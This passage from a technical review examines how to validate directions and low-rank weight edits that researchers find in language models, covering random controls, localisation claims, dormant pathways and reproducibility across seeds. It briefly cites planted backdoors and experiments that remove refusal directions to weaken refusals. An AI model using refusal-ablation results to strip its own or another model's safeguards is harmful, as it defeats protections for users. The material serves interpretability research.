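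| Location: the behaviour is located where the edit was made | Equally good edits elsewhere would do less | Well-optimised edits elsewhere work just as well |
| Prior existence: the model had the behaviour before the search | The search added too little to teach it | The same search produces it in a model known to lack it |

Much of the evidence on these claims comes from experiments on activations, but some of it also applies to weights. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified transformer, that a rank-one update to an attention block's value or output matrix can shift the residual stream only along a single direction, as a steering vector does. Updates to the query and key matrices change where the model attends, so it is less certain that activation results apply to them.

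### Sufficiency and necessity

Adding only a direction to a model that isn't showing a behaviour tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce it. Removing the direction from a model that does show the behaviour tests whether the direction is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it.

For example, suppose a model refuses a request whenever x + y is greater than 1, where x and y are the activations along two directions. Harmful requests give x = 2 and y = 0, and harmless ones give zero for both. Adding 2 along y makes the model refuse a harmless request, so y is sufficient to cause refusal. But removing y from a harmful request changes nothing, because y was already zero. An experimenter can therefore cause refusals with a direction that plays no part in the model's normal refusals. Mack's results on refusal fit this pattern, since many directions weakened refusals when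 added but few had an effect when removed.

Removing a component can also mislead, because other components may compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but switch on when another component is disabled. If y rose to 2 when x was removed, the model would still refuse, and x would look unnecessary even though it normally produces the refusal on its own. An experimenter can check for this by holding the later components at their original values while removing x.

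Even a component that passes the removal test may not do what it seems to do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, disabled five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. This lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head's normal activation on the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from disabling it.

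This head evidently carries something the model needs, but not a portable instruction to add. Quirke tested for such an instruction by copying the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control activation from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338. Quirke ran the full set of controls in roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no head transferred an operation cleanly. Quirke doesn't take this as proof that no transferable state exists, because the method's ability to detect one was confirmed only in limited settings.

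### Matched random controls

A matched random control shows how much effect any perturbation of the same kind would have had. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave Qwen2.5-3B short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They looked for directions that determine which colour the model gives. At the last mention of the cup, they replaced the activation's component along one or more directions with the corresponding component from another text, and counted how often the model gave the painting's colour.

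| Directions replaced | Painting's colour, one seed | Mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One random | 0.583 | 0.56 |
| One computed from a difference of averages | 0.583 | 0.59 |
| One learned | 0.883 | 0.96 |
| Two learned | 0.967 | – |
| Four learned | 1.000 | – |

The difference of averages did no better than the random control, although without that control it would have looked like a moderate success. The learned direction does have an effect, measured by its margin over the control, which is 0.30 in the single seed and 0.40 on average.

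Steele and colleagues attribute the high random score to the painting's colour leaking through any direction. This is surprising, because one random direction out of about 2,000 should contain very little of the activation, and replacing it should change almost nothing. The unaltered model may already give the painting's colour more than half the time. Running the same test without any replacement would show whether it does.

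A single random draw is not an adequate control. In a related test with steering vectors, three random vectors at the same layer produced rates between 0.02 and 0.57. The vector computed from averages scored 0.48, so it could look excellent or useless depending on which random vector it was compared with. Steele and colleagues therefore drew 20 random vectors, which scored between 0.16 and 0.58, and concluded that 0.48 was unremarkable. They also chose the best scale for every random vector, as they had for the computed one. A weight search also needs many random draws and equal selection, so if it keeps the best of many candidates, the control should be the best of equally many random ones.

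The choice of which quantity to match also matters. Two weight perturbations can have the same size and rank but very different effects on the activations, because a random read direction usually picks up little of the input. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) matched the activations instead. They studied Pythia models partway through training, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right continuation is Mary, but at this stage the 160-million-parameter model's raw output score was 0.753 higher for John.

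They replaced the activation at the second "John" with one from a sentence that had another name there. This moved the score difference to +0.200 in favour of Mary. A random vector of the same length moved it to +0.167. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from disrupting the old activation rather than from the content of the new one.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows how the behaviour changes with the scale R. If a direction controls a behaviour, its effect should grow over some range of scales and exceed the effect of random directions at the same scale. Reversing the direction should often reverse the effect too.

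An effect that grows smoothly with scale doesn't by itself establish that a direction controls behaviour. In Qwen, Quirke found a set of directions related to tasks such as picking the largest item. Adding them raised the log-probability of the intended answer steadily with the scale, by 0.222. But at a scale of 0.80 the ranking of the answers never changed, even when the competing answers were close, and controls with the same answer had a similar effect. By contrast, in a small transformer trained to add and subtract, one direction raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94 as the scale increased, while the best random direction of the same length reached only 0.33. This happened in one of three training runs, and the other two did not form a strong state of this kind to test.

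A perturbation's scale is easiest to interpret relative to the model's normal activity. If activations normally vary by about 1 along a direction, an effect at a scale of 1 is reasonable evidence that the model uses that direction. An effect that appears only at 50 is much weaker evidence, as with the write directions of the rank-one reasoning adapter described in the section on small fine-tunes.

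### Activations the model never produces

One objection to Mack's method was that it can push activations outside their normal range. Makelov and colleagues show how an intervention can succeed by doing this, even at a moderate scale.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both prompts, though changing it would affect later layers. Copying either number from A to B therefore has no effect on the output.

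Copying prompt A's component along the diagonal direction, (1,1)/√2, into prompt B's activation changes that activation from (−1,0) to (0,1). The second number is now 1, a value neither prompt produces, and the output changes as though the model had been given prompt A. The model has no working connection between the first number, which carries the information, and the second, which affects the output. The intervention creates one by activating what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. An experimenter might wrongly conclude from the changed output that the model stores the difference between the prompts along the diagonal.

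Makelov and colleagues found a real example of the illusion in the Mary and John task. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to store the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They think it unlikely that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel and that the intervention changed only one of them, because such pairs would then have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. They also found a direction elsewhere in the network that does carry the positions, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They conclude that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP.

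MLP layers are vulnerable because their output matrices discard much of their input. A matrix that maps 9,728 hidden values to 2,560 outputs discards at least 7,168 dimensions, so the hidden values can contain a lot of information that never leaves the block.

This matters for weight edits because Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit. The read direction a can pick up information that the original matrix W discards (Wa = 0), and the write direction b can be one the block normally doesn't write to. The edit then adds a connection that the model didn't have. Before claiming that the model uses a direction, a researcher could measure the length of Wa and how much the block's output normally varies along b. If both are close to zero, the edit's success isn't evidence that the model uses the direction.

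### Does a successful edit locate the behaviour?

Researchers often support a claim about where in a model a behaviour is located by editing that place and showing that the behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strong this evidence is. They repeated a study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The study's method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, then adds to each head's output a vector pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

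The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Fine-tuned GPT models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and Wang and Veitch multiplied the two scores. This prevents a model from scoring well with evasive answers that contain nothing false.

The first comparison seemed to support the claim that truthfulness is located in the 16 selected heads. Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect.

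However, ITI uses the same activations to select the heads and to compute the vectors. Where the classifier is inaccurate, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise, so the random heads may have performed worse because they received poor edits. To separate the quality of the edit from the choice of place, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each place. They trained rank-one adapters on the attention output matrices to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. They expressed each write direction as Wb, where W is the original output matrix, and set b to zero outside the heads being tested, so the edit could write only through those heads.

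| Where the edit writes | ITI vectors | Trained rank-one edits |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | No more truthful than with the 16 selected heads | Nearly ideal balance of truthfulness and informativeness |
| 16 selected heads | Clear improvement | About as good as editing all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the selected heads |
| One random head | – | 5 of 24 heads as good |

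None of the five successful single heads had an accurate classifier. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They add that a behaviour cannot usefully be said to be located in a place that is no better than a random one.

The choice of head makes some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the best result. If a random head succeeds about 5 times in 24, success at a head chosen in advance is at most about five times as likely when the behaviour is located there as when it is not. Such a success is therefore weak evidence for localisation. For sets of 16 heads, random choices often succeed, so the ratio is much closer to one.

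The edits were also only partly confined to the chosen head. The published method restricts the write direction to that head, but the read direction can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head may depend on information from the other 31. Restricting both directions would be a stricter test, and fewer random heads might pass it.

Another reply is that the ITI comparison is more informative, because an optimised edit may teach the model a new way to be truthful, while the ITI vectors stay closer to differences that already exist in its activations. But ITI gives poor vectors to poorly classified heads, so its results cannot show whether an edit failed because of the head or because of the vector.

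The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers. These heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, though Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of location either. Their experiment also tests only whether editing the heads is sufficient to change the behaviour. If disabling the 16 heads destroyed truthfulness and disabling other heads did not, that would support a different and stronger claim about location. Monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few heads would require this stronger claim, because otherwise edits elsewhere could change the behaviour without affecting those heads.

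Hase, Bansal and colleagues had found something similar for individual facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used Causal Tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They compared the results for 652 facts with the success of ROME, a method that overwrites a fact using a rank-one edit to an MLP output matrix. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

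ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This makes the experiment a weaker test of tracing, but it also makes a successful edit at one layer very weak evidence of where the fact is stored. The reason may be that a rank-one edit can use a dormant pathway to insert a fact through a layer that never held it.

Hase and colleagues also tried a task closer to what tracing measures, in which the edit had to make the model answer a noised prompt correctly. Tracing did help predict success on this task, although always choosing an early or middle layer worked better. A defender of tracing can reasonably say that finding where information is present is different from finding where to edit.

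### Existing behaviour or taught behaviour

If an edit destroys an ability, the model must have had that ability before the edit. When an edit makes a new behaviour appear, it is harder to tell whether the model was already capable of it. Planted backdoors are one clear case where it was, and RandOpt and TinyLoRA add too little information to teach a model much.

Larger changes, even to a single component, can supply an ability that the model lacks. In fully trained Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin identified an attention head that lowers the score of the repeated name. Early in training, the same head in the 160-million-parameter model directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention and barely lowered the name's score. Copying the head's final weights into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement that training brought.

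Those weights came from later training, so the early model can't have contained this skill in a finished form. But someone who found the same weights by searching might well have claimed to have discovered a hidden ability. One head in the smallest model has about 200,000 weights, which can hold much more new content than TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. The rest of the early model must still have been able to work with the new head, so the skill can be partly existing and partly taught.

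An untrained network is a useful control because it has no learned behaviour to find. RandOpt failed on untrained networks, as it should. Steele and colleagues learned their directions with a different method, Distributed Alignment Search. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) cites earlier work in which this method produced substantial effects even in randomly initialised models. Training a direction to have an effect can therefore create the mechanism the researcher set out to find. In reply to this kind of objection, Steele and colleagues point out that directions trained on hypothetical situations also controlled the colours in beliefs and memories, without being trained to.

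### The Perturbation method

Rozner and Shain avoid training for the effect they want to measure. They fine-tune a model on one deliberately wrong example and observe which other sentences the change affects. They reason that if a model uses the same representation for two sentences, damaging that representation by training on one should also affect how the model handles the other. Their method updates all the model's weights, so the perturbation is not restricted to a low rank.

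For example, they train a model to fill the gap in "A … quacks" with the invented word "glam" instead of "duck". The loss is

log p(duck) − log p(glam)

and training usually takes between one and five steps. They then test the model on another sentence where "duck" belongs. If p is the probability before training and p̃ the probability after it, the transfer is

log [ p̃(glam)/p(glam) × p(duck)/p̃(duck) ]

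If the probability of "glam" doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 and the probability of "duck" halves from 0.40 to 0.20, the transfer is log 4, or about 1.39. A model that distinguishes the bird from the food should show more transfer to other sentences about the bird.

One experiment compared the "-er" in words like "teacher" with the "-er" in words like "taller". The score is 1 if transfer within a class always exceeds transfer between classes, and 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 after training and 0.52 with random weights. Some transfer occurred in the untrained model, but it came from words that shared a token. For different senses of 20 nouns, five trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.87, and their untrained versions scored between 0.50 and 0.56.

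The method can also show when a distinction develops. Rozner and Shain tested Pythia 1.4B on sentences such as "I know who the man liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". Early in training, a change to how the model handled one such construction spread equally to other constructions with a missing object and to closely matched sentences without one. By step 2,000, the model had begun to distinguish them, and by the end of training the change spread much more to the constructions with a missing object. The change hardly affected the model's general performance. In a check on ordinary text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 23.58 to 23.60.

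This is good evidence that the distinction already existed in the model, because a single wrong example contains no information about which other sentences belong in the same class. However, the method doesn't show where or how the model stores the distinction, or how to control it. It also depends on the researcher's choice of comparison sentences, and it worked less well for words of several tokens. Rozner and Shain suggest trying it with updates limited to particular layers or with small adapters, which would bring it closer to the other searches.

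### Off-target effects

Researchers tend to name a direction after the behaviour they were looking for, but the same direction may also affect other behaviours. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main data set contains five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, sexual, deceptive, in breach of copyright, or against a platform's policy.

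For each request, they recorded the model's activations under an instruction to comply and under an instruction to refuse. For each of the five categories, they found the two directions along which the difference between these activations varied most. They then removed those two directions and measured how much the model's preference between the answers REFUSE and COMPLY changed for that category and for the other four. The table gives the average size of the change in log-probability over the last 12 layers.

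| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The average off-target effect was 91% to 96% of the intended effect. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected sexual and harmful requests, but removing the directions for sexual or harmful requests had little effect on deceptive ones.

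Sharma and colleagues tried to predict these effects from the subspace overlap between categories. Overlap helped identify pairs that could affect each other, but it predicted the size of the effect poorly. In Llama-3.3-70B the correlation was about 0.35, which accounts for only 12% of the variation, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Large effects occurred mainly when two categories overlapped and the removed directions were also close to those most associated with the choice between refusing and complying.

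Much of the spillover may come from the experiment's design. All five categories use the same two answers, and the removed directions could include whatever separates refusing from complying in general. In that case, the experiment removed much the same behaviour five times. Removing refusal and measuring something less related, such as sycophancy, would be a harder test of how widely an intervention's effects spread.

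The random control is also weaker than it looks in the table. It removes the same number of directions, but two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space account for only about a two-thousandth of an activation's squared length on average, so removing them changes almost nothing. The learned directions account for much more because the method selects directions with high variation. A better control would remove directions that account for just as much but have nothing to do with refusal.

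Off-target effects matter for safety and for claims about how the model uses a direction. If a direction affects several behaviours, the model may be using it for something more general than its label. A small example is the "German" subcomponent that also damaged Italian.

### The five claims in the six cases

All six searches found perturbations with some effect, but the searches support the other claims to very different degrees. In the table, "not shown" means that the evidence in the earlier sections doesn't establish the claim.

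| Case | Effect | Generality | Use | Location | Prior existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in later activations | Yes, though the comparison with random vectors was informal | Good for some vectors; poor for the arithmetic adapter | Not shown; removing single refusal directions usually did little | Not shown | Certain for the planted backdoors; doubtful for arithmetic in Portuguese |
| Change in outputs | Yes for three vectors | Tested only on new prompts from the same scenarios | Not shown | Not shown; the adapters covered every layer | Plausible, since chat models already vary their manner |
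| Task score | Yes | Yes, on new problems of the same kind | Not shown | Not shown; RandOpt changes all the weights | Strong for RandOpt and TinyLoRA, though part of the ability is formatting |
| Small fine-tunes on a behaviour | Yes | Good for sycophancy, including unfamiliar questions | Not shown for the original model | Not shown | Unclear, because fine-tuning can teach |
| Rescaling a component | Yes | Yes for German, but with damage to Italian | Partial; the component belongs to the original weights, but reversing it is not the same as removing it | Partial; a freer edit to the same matrix was less precise | Certain, because the edit destroyed an existing ability |
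| Another model as editor | Yes | Yes, on test problems not used in the search | Partial; Astra traced the looping to a direction, but reversed it instead of only removing it | Weak; edits to early, middle and final parts of the model all worked | Strong for much of the mathematics, which the model could already do with thinking off |

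## How to check that a found direction is reproducible

The five claims in that table are all about one perturbation. They don't establish whether a second search would find it again, and "finding it again" can mean four different things.

| What recurs | How to check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same numbers | Load the released adapter, rerun the same prompts and compare the scores | The adapter may be a lucky find that no other search would repeat |
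| The same subspace | Train again with another seed and compare the read and write directions | All the runs may share a flaw in the training data |
| The same effect on activations | Run both adapters on the same texts and compare the changes they cause | The adapters may differ on other texts |
| The same behaviour | Score both adapters on new prompts | The two may produce it in unrelated ways |

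Anyone with the files can do the first check, as with the Qwen edits that Kundu released. Reproducing the training results is harder, even with the same seed. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. When they repeated some configurations with the same eight seeds, the average scores changed by −0.37 to +0.55 points.

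Individual answers can change more than the scores do. For one experiment, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth rebuilt a control adapter and compared it with the original on a task that asks for a fixed JSON format. They required the two adapters to agree on 95% of the answers. The adapters agreed on 530 of 614, or 86%, although their accuracies differed by only 0.33 points. Ali and Pouth report this as a failed check.

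### Why two adapters' factors cannot be compared directly

A low-rank perturbation is ΔW = R · B · Aᵀ, where the r columns of A are the read directions and the r columns of B the write directions. Let M be any invertible matrix of r by r numbers. Because M⁻¹M is the identity matrix, putting it between the factors changes nothing:

B · Aᵀ = (B · M⁻¹) · (M · Aᵀ)

In the usual LoRA notation, this is BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA). The new factors give the same ΔW, so the model behaves identically, but every read and write direction may change.

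Suppose a rank-two adapter reads along (1,0) and (0,1) and writes along the same two directions. For the input (3,2), it adds (3,0) and (0,2), which sum to (3,2). A second adapter reads along (1,1) and (0,1) and writes along (1,0) and (−1,1) respectively. For the same input, its first read direction gives 5, so it adds (5,0), and its second gives 2, so it adds (−2,2). The total is again (3,2), and the two adapters agree on every other input. Someone interpreting the second adapter might search for texts that contain the pattern (1,1), which has no special role in the first adapter.

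At rank 64, M has 4,096 entries, and almost any values for them work. The version that training reaches depends partly on the random starting values. Masiak and colleagues therefore regard the individual components of an ordinary adapter as unidentifiable above rank one. Their TopKLoRA removes most of this freedom. It sets negative amounts to zero, which rules out sign changes, and keeps only the k largest, which rules out mixing the pairs or rescaling just one of them. Only the order of the pairs and one positive scale shared by all of them can still vary.

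At rank one, M is a single non-zero number m. The read direction a becomes m·a and the write direction b becomes b/m, so each stays on its original line. If both have length one, m can only be 1 or −1. Two runs can therefore find opposite read directions for the same perturbation if their write directions are also opposite. If only one direction is flipped, the perturbation has the reverse effect.

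Comparisons between runs should therefore use ΔW itself or the subspaces it reads from and writes to, since neither depends on M. The simplest measure flattens each ΔW into a vector and takes the cosine similarity, which also doesn't depend on the scale R.

### Subspace overlap and its chance level

The cosine can be low even when two perturbations write to the same subspace, because they may connect it to different inputs. Subspace overlap compares one side at a time. Let the k columns of U be orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other) and span the write directions of the first perturbation. Let V do the same for the second. Then

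overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of UᵀV is the cosine of the angle between one column of U and one of V, so the overlap is the sum of k² squared cosines, divided by k. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Any orthonormal bases for the same subspaces give the same value.

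Random subspaces also have some overlap. The squared cosines between a unit vector and a complete set of d orthonormal directions add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. Comparing two k-dimensional subspaces involves k² squared cosines, so their expected sum is k²/d, and dividing by k gives a chance level of k/d. For d = 4,096, this is about 0.0005 when k = 2 and about 0.016 when k = 64.

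Whether an overlap is above chance depends on the number of dimensions. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, this is about a thousand times the overlap expected between two random planes. In three dimensions, it is below the expected overlap of 0.67.

In the original LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues compared adapter subspaces across ranks and seeds, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The strongest direction of a rank-8 adapter overlapped substantially with that of a rank-64 adapter, while the others did not. They suggested that the weaker directions might be mostly random noise accumulated in training. A single score over all eight directions would largely hide this pattern, since one perfectly shared direction out of eight gives only 0.125. It is better to report the overlap for the strongest direction, the strongest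 two, and so on.

An overlap far above chance can still be tiny. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 adapters trained on different documents. The cosine averaged 0.0066 across the 11,175 pairs. Random rank-8 updates of the same shapes would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.00002, so even the least similar pair was 192 standard deviations above chance. The adapters had something in common, but for most purposes they were orthogonal. Adapters trained on similar documents were hardly closer than the rest, and similarity between documents explained about 1.5% of the variation in overlap.

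A second reference point is the overlap between runs that should agree. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) studies adapters trained with different teacher models. It divides the overlap between adapters with different teachers by the overlap between adapters with the same teacher but different training data. A ratio of 1 means that changing the teacher makes no more difference than changing the data. For a search, the equivalent is to compare the overlap between directions for different behaviours with the overlap between reruns for the same behaviour.

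### Different weights with the same effect

Comparing weights can be misleading because real inputs do not fill the whole input space. Suppose the two entries of an input are always equal, as in (1,1) or (3,3). One adapter reads along (1,0), another reads along (0,1), and both write along b. The cosine between their weight changes is zero, but they add the same vector on every input that occurs.

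*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares LoRA adapters trained from different seeds in networks that predict brain activity. The adapters had an average cosine similarity of only 0.026. The outputs of a single adapted matrix on real inputs agreed somewhat better, at 0.151, and the changes in the final predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The paper attributes the low cosine to LoRA's random initial read directions, which change little in training, so adapters from different seeds read from nearly orthogonal subspaces whatever they learn. It recommends comparing adapters by their activations.

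Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth measured stability within a single training run and found that the input side was more stable than the output side. They compared the strongest directions of the weight gradient at the first and last steps, rescaling the overlap so that 0 is chance and 1 is identity. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the overlap was 0.415 on the input side and 0.108 on the output side. On the JSON task, it was 0.190 and 0.059. Because these figures come from one run per task and describe change over time, they are not direct evidence against the opposite result for agreement between seeds.

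The two findings are compatible because the gradient shows which input directions suit the task, but an adapter can apparently work without them if its write directions can be trained. In the same study, freezing the read directions of a rank-two adapter gave about 77% to 78% on the JSON task, while freezing the write directions gave 58% to 65%. Freezing the read directions at random values also worked better than freezing the write directions. Matching read directions are therefore a poor requirement for a successful rerun.

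Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth suggest that the output directions an adapter needs move during training while the input directions stay roughly in place. They tested the claim about input directions with eight seeds and rules set in advance. They froze the input directions either where a trained adapter had ended up or where the gradient pointed at the first step. If the input directions barely move, the two should do about equally well. The directions from the trained adapter beat the control by 3.85 points (interval 1.40 to 6.35), and those from the first gradient beat it by 0.96 (−1.28 to 3.22). They report the result as "unresolved", as their rules required for this pattern. The control was the rebuilt one that had failed its check.

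They also tested how much overlap an adapter needs. They froze the write directions at chosen angles to those an ordinary adapter learns, then trained the read directions. With an overlap of zero, the adapters recovered 18% of the accuracy lost by freezing on OpenBookQA and 8% on the JSON task. With an overlap of 0.25, they recovered 91% and 87%, probably because the read side can grow to make up for a weaker component. An overlap of 0.25 between two runs therefore does not mean 25% agreement in what they do.

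### When a subspace recurs but its directions do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in sparse autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the others, and ten times as much training only reduced that share to about 8%.

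The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with artificial data generated from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them crowded into one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features for the crowded 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently.

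In GPT-2, the shared region is much less compact. The unstable features effectively fill 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would have an overlap of about 0.6. The stronger evidence for a shared region is that the main directions of one run accounted for the features of a second run almost as well as the second run's own directions did. The authors do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. They studied features that describe activations, so whether separately trained weight perturbations behave the same way would have to be tested separately.

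Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2. Most of those features did not reappear, yet their automatic descriptions could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a direction is reproducible.

### Many directions for one behaviour

The same behaviour can also come from directions that have nothing in common. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, July 2024) shows that two training runs could find the same behaviour even if their directions had zero overlap. It doesn't show that separate runs would find different directions, because its vectors were constructed to be orthogonal.

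One explanation is that there is a single "code" direction c, and every vector contains a little of it. The squared cosines between c and a set of orthogonal vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so if 800 orthogonal vectors share c equally, each can have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. They would be only slightly better aligned with c than random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction.

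This explanation also predicts that the average of the vectors should steer the model, because it has the same component along c as a typical vector. In the discussion of the post, however, averaging the first 20 did not steer the model effectively. In another check, different coding vectors added at layer 8 led to nearly parallel activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The last vectors were less parallel at layer 16 and produced code less reliably. These results fit a network that maps many different early perturbations to the same later state. A comparison of two searches should therefore look at a later layer as well as the place where the perturbation acts.

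### How much one run differs from the next

Comparing a model with only one fine-tuned copy does not separate the effect of the training from chance differences in that run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures the two separately. Chen, Le and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA to call software functions, then repeated the training with new seeds. For each model, they built a graph linking autoencoder features in layer 14 to features in layer 22 that were active on the same texts, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the distance between two graphs as the share of their combined links that appear in only one of them.

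| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model and fine-tuned model | 0.057 to 0.061 |
| Two fine-tuned models with different seeds | 0.034 to 0.038 |

The distance between two runs was thus more than half the distance from a run to the original model. If the accidental changes in two runs rarely involve the same links, those in each run account for half of the distance between the runs, or about 0.018. This is roughly 30% of a run's distance from the original model, and the rest comes from changes that fine-tuning produced in both runs. A researcher with only one run could not have told these shared changes from the accidental ones.

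The same comparison gave no clear result for DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models it produced were about as far from the original model as from one another. The training may still have made a change that all the runs share, so Chen and colleagues conclude only that they did not detect one.

They also withdrew an earlier finding. After 12, 29 and 60 steps of DPO, 0, 2 and 4 out of four runs had stood out from the noise, which looked like a growing effect. But they had built some of the graphs on a different type of GPU. The same model gives slightly different activations on different hardware, and this changed the graphs about as much as changing the seed did. When they rebuilt all the graphs on one type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3.

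The number of runs limits how strong the statistical evidence can be, however large the effect. Suppose fine-tuning does nothing beyond the variation between reruns, so that the original model is like one more run. With k reruns, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the original is at most 1/(k + 1). Four reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Chen and colleagues later made 20, all of which stood out. The calculation is idealised, since every run starts from the original, which is never itself one of the runs.

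Comparing two procedures takes fewer runs. If the procedures don't differ, the two-sided probability that all four runs of one score higher than all four runs of the other is 2 in 70, or about 0.03. A searcher could compare four trained perturbations with four matched random ones in this way.

### Choosing the best of many directions

Searches usually produce many candidates, and the best one may have scored well by luck. Suppose someone tests 32 useless directions, each with a 5% chance of passing by accident. On average, 1.6 of them will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³², or about 0.81. In practice, the tests often use the same prompts, so they are not independent. False successes then tend to occur together and can seem to confirm one another.

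The winning score is also too high. If every direction leaves the true success rate at 50%, each direction's score on 100 prompts has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 32 will then score about 60% on average, and its score should fall back to about 50% on new prompts.

The best remedy is to retest the directions that passed on prompts that weren't used to choose them. If each useless direction again has a 5% chance of passing, the expected number of useless directions falls from 1.6 after the first round to 0.08 after the second. Another is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then relaxes the limit slightly for each next-smallest p-value. Of 258 main tests, 151 had passed their own thresholds, and 117 still passed after the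 correction. Neither remedy works if the researcher forgets to count the directions they dismissed by eye.

### A protocol for checking a direction

No single test covers all these problems. The following steps combine the safeguards from these studies with those that the earlier experiments lacked.

1. Write down the hypothesis before the final test. This should include the behaviour, the way of measuring it, the number of candidates and the result that would count as failure. A dated record can reveal a success criterion that changed after the results came in. A public registry is stronger than a private file, because outsiders can check the date.

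2. Repeat the search with several seeds, changing both the starting values and the order of the data. This detects a direction that was an accident of one run. Compare the read and write subspaces, the later activations and the behaviour separately, since any of them may recur without the others. More seeds won't reveal a fault in the training examples that affects every run, such as longer answers on one side of a contrast.

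3. Repeat it with different prompts. If a direction came from a single prompt, as many of Mack's did, it may depend on that prompt's subject or wording. Paraphrases test the wording, and prompts on new subjects test whether the description of the behaviour is too broad.

4. Keep three sets of data: one to find the directions, one to choose among them and to set the scale, and one for a single final test. A large drop between the second and third sets is a sign of lucky selection. Masiak and colleagues kept their final set out of the search in this way. Anyone who adjusts the method after seeing the final result needs a fresh set.

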